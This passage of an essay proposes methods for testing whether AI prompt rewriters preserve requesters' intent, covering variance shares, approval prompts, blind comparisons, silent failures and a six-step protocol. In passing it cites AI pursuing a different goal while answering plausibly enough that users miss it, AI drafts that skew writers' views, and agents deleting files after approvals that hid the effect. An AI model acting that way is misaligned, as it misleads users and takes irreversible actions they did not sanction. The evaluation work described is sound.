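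To test a rewriter, a developer could put it in front of a fixed executor and calculate the shares with and without it. A good rewriter should make the answers less sensitive to wording while keeping them sensitive to intent. But the shares alone can hide a bad one. Suppose a rewriter adds "assume a typical trip" to every question about the airport:

| | Average answers | Variance from intent | Variance from wording | Random variance | IS | ICI |
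|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriter | 20 and 40 minutes | 100 | 4 | 96 | 50% | 0.66 |
| Rewriter adds "typical" | 25 and 35 minutes | 25 | 0 | 15 | 63% | 0.77 |

Both scores rise, although the answers now differ only half as much between the two trips. The rewriter removed much of the useful variation but even more of the random variation. A developer should therefore report the variances as well as the shares.

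The person who sets up the test also has to decide beforehand which requests have the same intent. A rewriter that turns "thrawn" and "stubborn" into the same text scores higher if they count as two wordings of one intent, and lower if they count as two intents. The method therefore can't settle the dispute between the first and third views, because that person has to settle it before the test begins.

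It also assigns a single intent to each prompt, so it can't represent two people who type the same six words about Seattle but want different pictures. Only the requesters can say which picture they wanted.

### Approval before the executor acts

Asking for approval seems the most direct way to involve requesters, but people often approve things they haven't read. How closely they read depends partly on what they are asked to approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the coding agent's plans. Some of this difference is reasonable because most individual commands are harmless and plans are open to discussion.

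Careful people also skip checks. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did so more often than others. A survey can't show why, but people who use agents heavily may encounter more problems and more prompts.

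Even someone who reads an approval prompt may not learn what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and linked 31 of them to approval prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. A rewritten request can have the same weakness. A requester might approve "Delete unneeded files" without knowing which files the agent considers unneeded, so a useful approval screen would list them.

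A rejection can be ambiguous too. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They recommend that tools distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting an entire approach. Someone who rejects "at sunset" may want a different time of day or want the rewriter to stop choosing the light. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired.

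Researchers can test whether requesters' approval is informative by including some rewrites already known to keep or change the meaning. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) did this with automatic reviewers, which had to pass identical texts and flag texts whose meaning had changed. In a study of requesters, researchers could deliberately drop a condition from some rewrites, without carrying any of them out. If most people approve those rewrites, their approval of the others is weak evidence that their intent was preserved.

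### Choosing without knowing which is which

In a blind choice, the requester compares a result from the original request with one from the rewrite, shown in random order and without labels. This tests the results directly and prevents people from favoring a version because they know an AI improved it or because they wrote it. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) used a similar design for sound editing. Participants typed whatever change they wanted to an audio clip, and users later compared two versions for each request. To measure intent, the same person should make the request and judge the results, as in the study by Bodonhelyi and colleagues.

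The requester's choice is still imperfect evidence of intent. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. Participants failed to detect 91% of these swaps, and many justified the rejected answer by citing details that appeared only in it. This shows that a plausible explanation is poor evidence of a firm preference, at least for texts people have no stake in, though it doesn't show that the original choices were random. People would probably notice more swaps that affected them, such as being given a hotel next to the station they had asked to avoid.

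Seeing the results can also change what people want. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that people who graded AI outputs revised their criteria while grading, which the study calls "criteria drift". They needed criteria to grade the outputs but worked out those criteria partly by seeing the outputs. This is a serious objection to recording a requester's wishes in advance, because some wishes don't exist yet. A requester may realize that the Space Needle must be in the middle only after seeing four pictures.

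Seeing a rewrite can also persuade someone to accept it. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who wrote with an AI felt in control because they could reject its suggestions. But one participant said a suggestion "kinda convinced me that the cons are more", and then thought less about the pros. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks how much of this kind of change is real refinement and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs people saw.

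An experiment could help separate the two. Requesters would write down their conditions. Half of them, chosen at random, would then see results from the original request, the other half would see results from the rewrite, and everyone would revise their conditions. If both groups add that the Space Needle must be in the middle, seeing any picture probably helped them discover a wish. If only the group shown the rewrite's results now wants a sunset, the rewrite probably gave them the idea. The new wish would still be real, but the developer couldn't use it as evidence that the rewriter had understood the original one.

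### Liking a result that says something else

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that people can endorse a text that misrepresents them. In the main study, 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs on political questions. An AI model then wrote a version from each person's rating, notes or finished paragraph, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion.

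Writers edited the AI's version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. But readers who didn't know which texts involved AI rated the writers as more extreme, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and more confident, by 7.8 points, when they read the AI's version. Most writers said they did not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme. In a follow-up study, warning writers about such effects did not reliably change how often they edited the AI's version or preferred it.

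Of the writers who preferred the AI's version, 52% said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Some were probably right, because a paragraph, like a request, is an imperfect record of what someone means. The distortion was also smaller when the model had the person's full paragraph to work from, as a rewriter usually does. But people also valued clarity and information, and the AI added a lot of both, so their overall preference doesn't show that they accepted each of the other changes.

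A result that someone likes can therefore lie outside I, which contains only what they would accept *as what they asked for*. The daughter in Aberdeen might love the speech and still say, if asked, that she had wanted "thrawn". So researchers should ask the requester which result they prefer and, separately, which is closer to the request.

### Corrections afterward

Counting how often people edit, undo or complain about results takes little effort and uses real requests. A specific correction is also strong evidence of what the requester meant, as when someone cancels a booking and writes "I said refundable".

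A user's silence is weak evidence that the AI did what they wanted. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a model look for failures in 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the collection that Sarkar and colleagues also used. In 79% of the conversations with a failure, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and in only 12% was the failure clearly visible. One common type was the "silent mismatch", in which the AI pursued a different goal from the user's but answered so plausibly that nobody mentioned it. Newer models failed much less often on a sample of the same messages, but most of their failures were still invisible. The model that labelled the conversations had no access to the users either, so it may have counted some satisfied users as disappointed and missed some who were disappointed.

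People have many reasons not to complain. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) restarted the conversation or tried another AI system, and some inexperienced users didn't know they could give feedback. A low edit rate can also reflect good prose. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that authors changed AI-written abstracts less than human-written ones, mainly because of qualities such as readability.

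This can reverse a comparison between two rewriters. In this invented example, the smoother rewriter fails more often, but its users notice less:

| Rewriter | Requests that fail | Failures that users report | Complaints per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5% | 30% | 15 |
| Smooth | 8% | 12% | about 10 |

A company that relied on complaints would choose the smooth one. To correct for this, it could ask a random sample of requesters, including those who never complained, whether they got what they asked for.

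### A combined test

No single measure is sufficient, but the measures have different weaknesses, so a developer can combine them. The protocol below is a new proposal with no track record. It is meant for testing a rewriter on a few hundred real requests before release, because few people would answer so many questions about an ordinary search.

| Step | View it mainly serves | What it can miss |
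|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the purpose, the hard conditions and any wording to keep | all three | wishes the requester has yet to discover |
| 2. Check the rewrite against the conditions | same meaning | changes in what the executor is likely to do |
| 3. Compare outcomes from both versions | requester's purpose | wishes nobody recorded |
| 4. Ask the requester blind | requester's purpose | losses the requester doesn't notice |
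| 5. Look for a shared direction of change | what is particular | a bad change to a single request |
| 6. Report failures by severity | requester's purpose, including loyalty | rare failures in a small sample |

The requester completes step 1 before any rewriting. The rewriter must not see the notes from this step, because it wouldn't have them in normal use. For some tasks, researchers can instead give participants a known target, as in the experiment where people tried to reproduce a picture. Requesters may add conditions later, but the record should show when they did so and what they had just seen.

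In step 2, human or model judges check each rewrite against the list of conditions. Some rewrites should contain deliberate errors, to measure how many the judges catch.

In step 3, the developer runs both versions many times with the same executor, then reports the three similarity figures and the share of results that meet every hard condition. A rewriter that raises this share has probably helped. If it leaves the share unchanged but makes the results much more alike, it may have removed options the requester would have liked.

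In step 4, the requester sees pairs of unlabelled results and says which they prefer and which is closer to what they asked for. In some pairs, both results should come from the original request, to measure how often people prefer one when the rewriter can't be the reason. The requester sees the rewritten text only after answering, so that it doesn't influence their choice, and then marks any change they would not have allowed.

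Step 5 looks for the kind of drift that experiments have found in rewritten posts and essays. Let eᵢ be the embedding of request i and eᵢ′ the embedding of its rewrite. Dividing each change by its length leaves only its direction:

uᵢ = (eᵢ′ − eᵢ) / |eᵢ′ − eᵢ|

shared direction = |u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ| / n

The result is 1 if all the rewrites move in the same direction, and about 1/√n if their directions are unrelated, which is 0.1 for 100 requests. A high value may be harmless, for example if every rewrite became longer or took on the format that a search engine needs. Someone has to read a sample to find out what the shared change is, preferably alongside human rewrites of the same requests.

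Step 6 keeps serious failures from disappearing into an average. Anthropic graded harm from coding agents on a scale from 0, for easily reversible actions such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. A scale for requests could be simpler:

| Failures in 1,000 requests (invented) | Rewriter A | Rewriter B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as an unwanted sunset | 40 | 10 |
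| Costly, such as a non-refundable room | 2 | 2 |
| Irreversible, such as deleted files | 0 | 3 |
| All failures | 4.2% | 1.5% |

Rewriter B has the better total, but few people would trust it with their files. Although Rewriter A had no irreversible failures in 1,000 requests, its true rate of such failures could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

### When the steps disagree

A rewrite can fail step 2 but do well in step 4, as the added sunset might for the person decorating the holiday flat. The addition did no harm in that case, but that doesn't justify adding a sunset to everyone's request.

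Deleting "with no umbrellas" also fails step 2 but can pass step 3. Here the outcomes should count for more, because more of the pictures have no umbrellas.

A preference shouldn't cancel a hard condition when the requester didn't know the condition was broken. Suppose the traveler to Lyon prefers the hotel that the rewritten request led to but hasn't noticed that the room is non-refundable. The researchers should point this out and ask again. If the traveler still wants the room, they have changed the request themselves, but the researchers should still count the rewriter's mistake.

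Finally, every request can pass the first four steps while step 5 shows that hundreds were changed in the same way. Each family may be happy with its speech even though the rewriter has replaced "thrawn", "crabbit" and "ill-trickit" with "stubborn", "grumpy" and "mischievous". Asking the requesters again is unlikely to reveal much, since they have already accepted the results. The developer has to read the rewrites together and decide whether the executor needed the common words.
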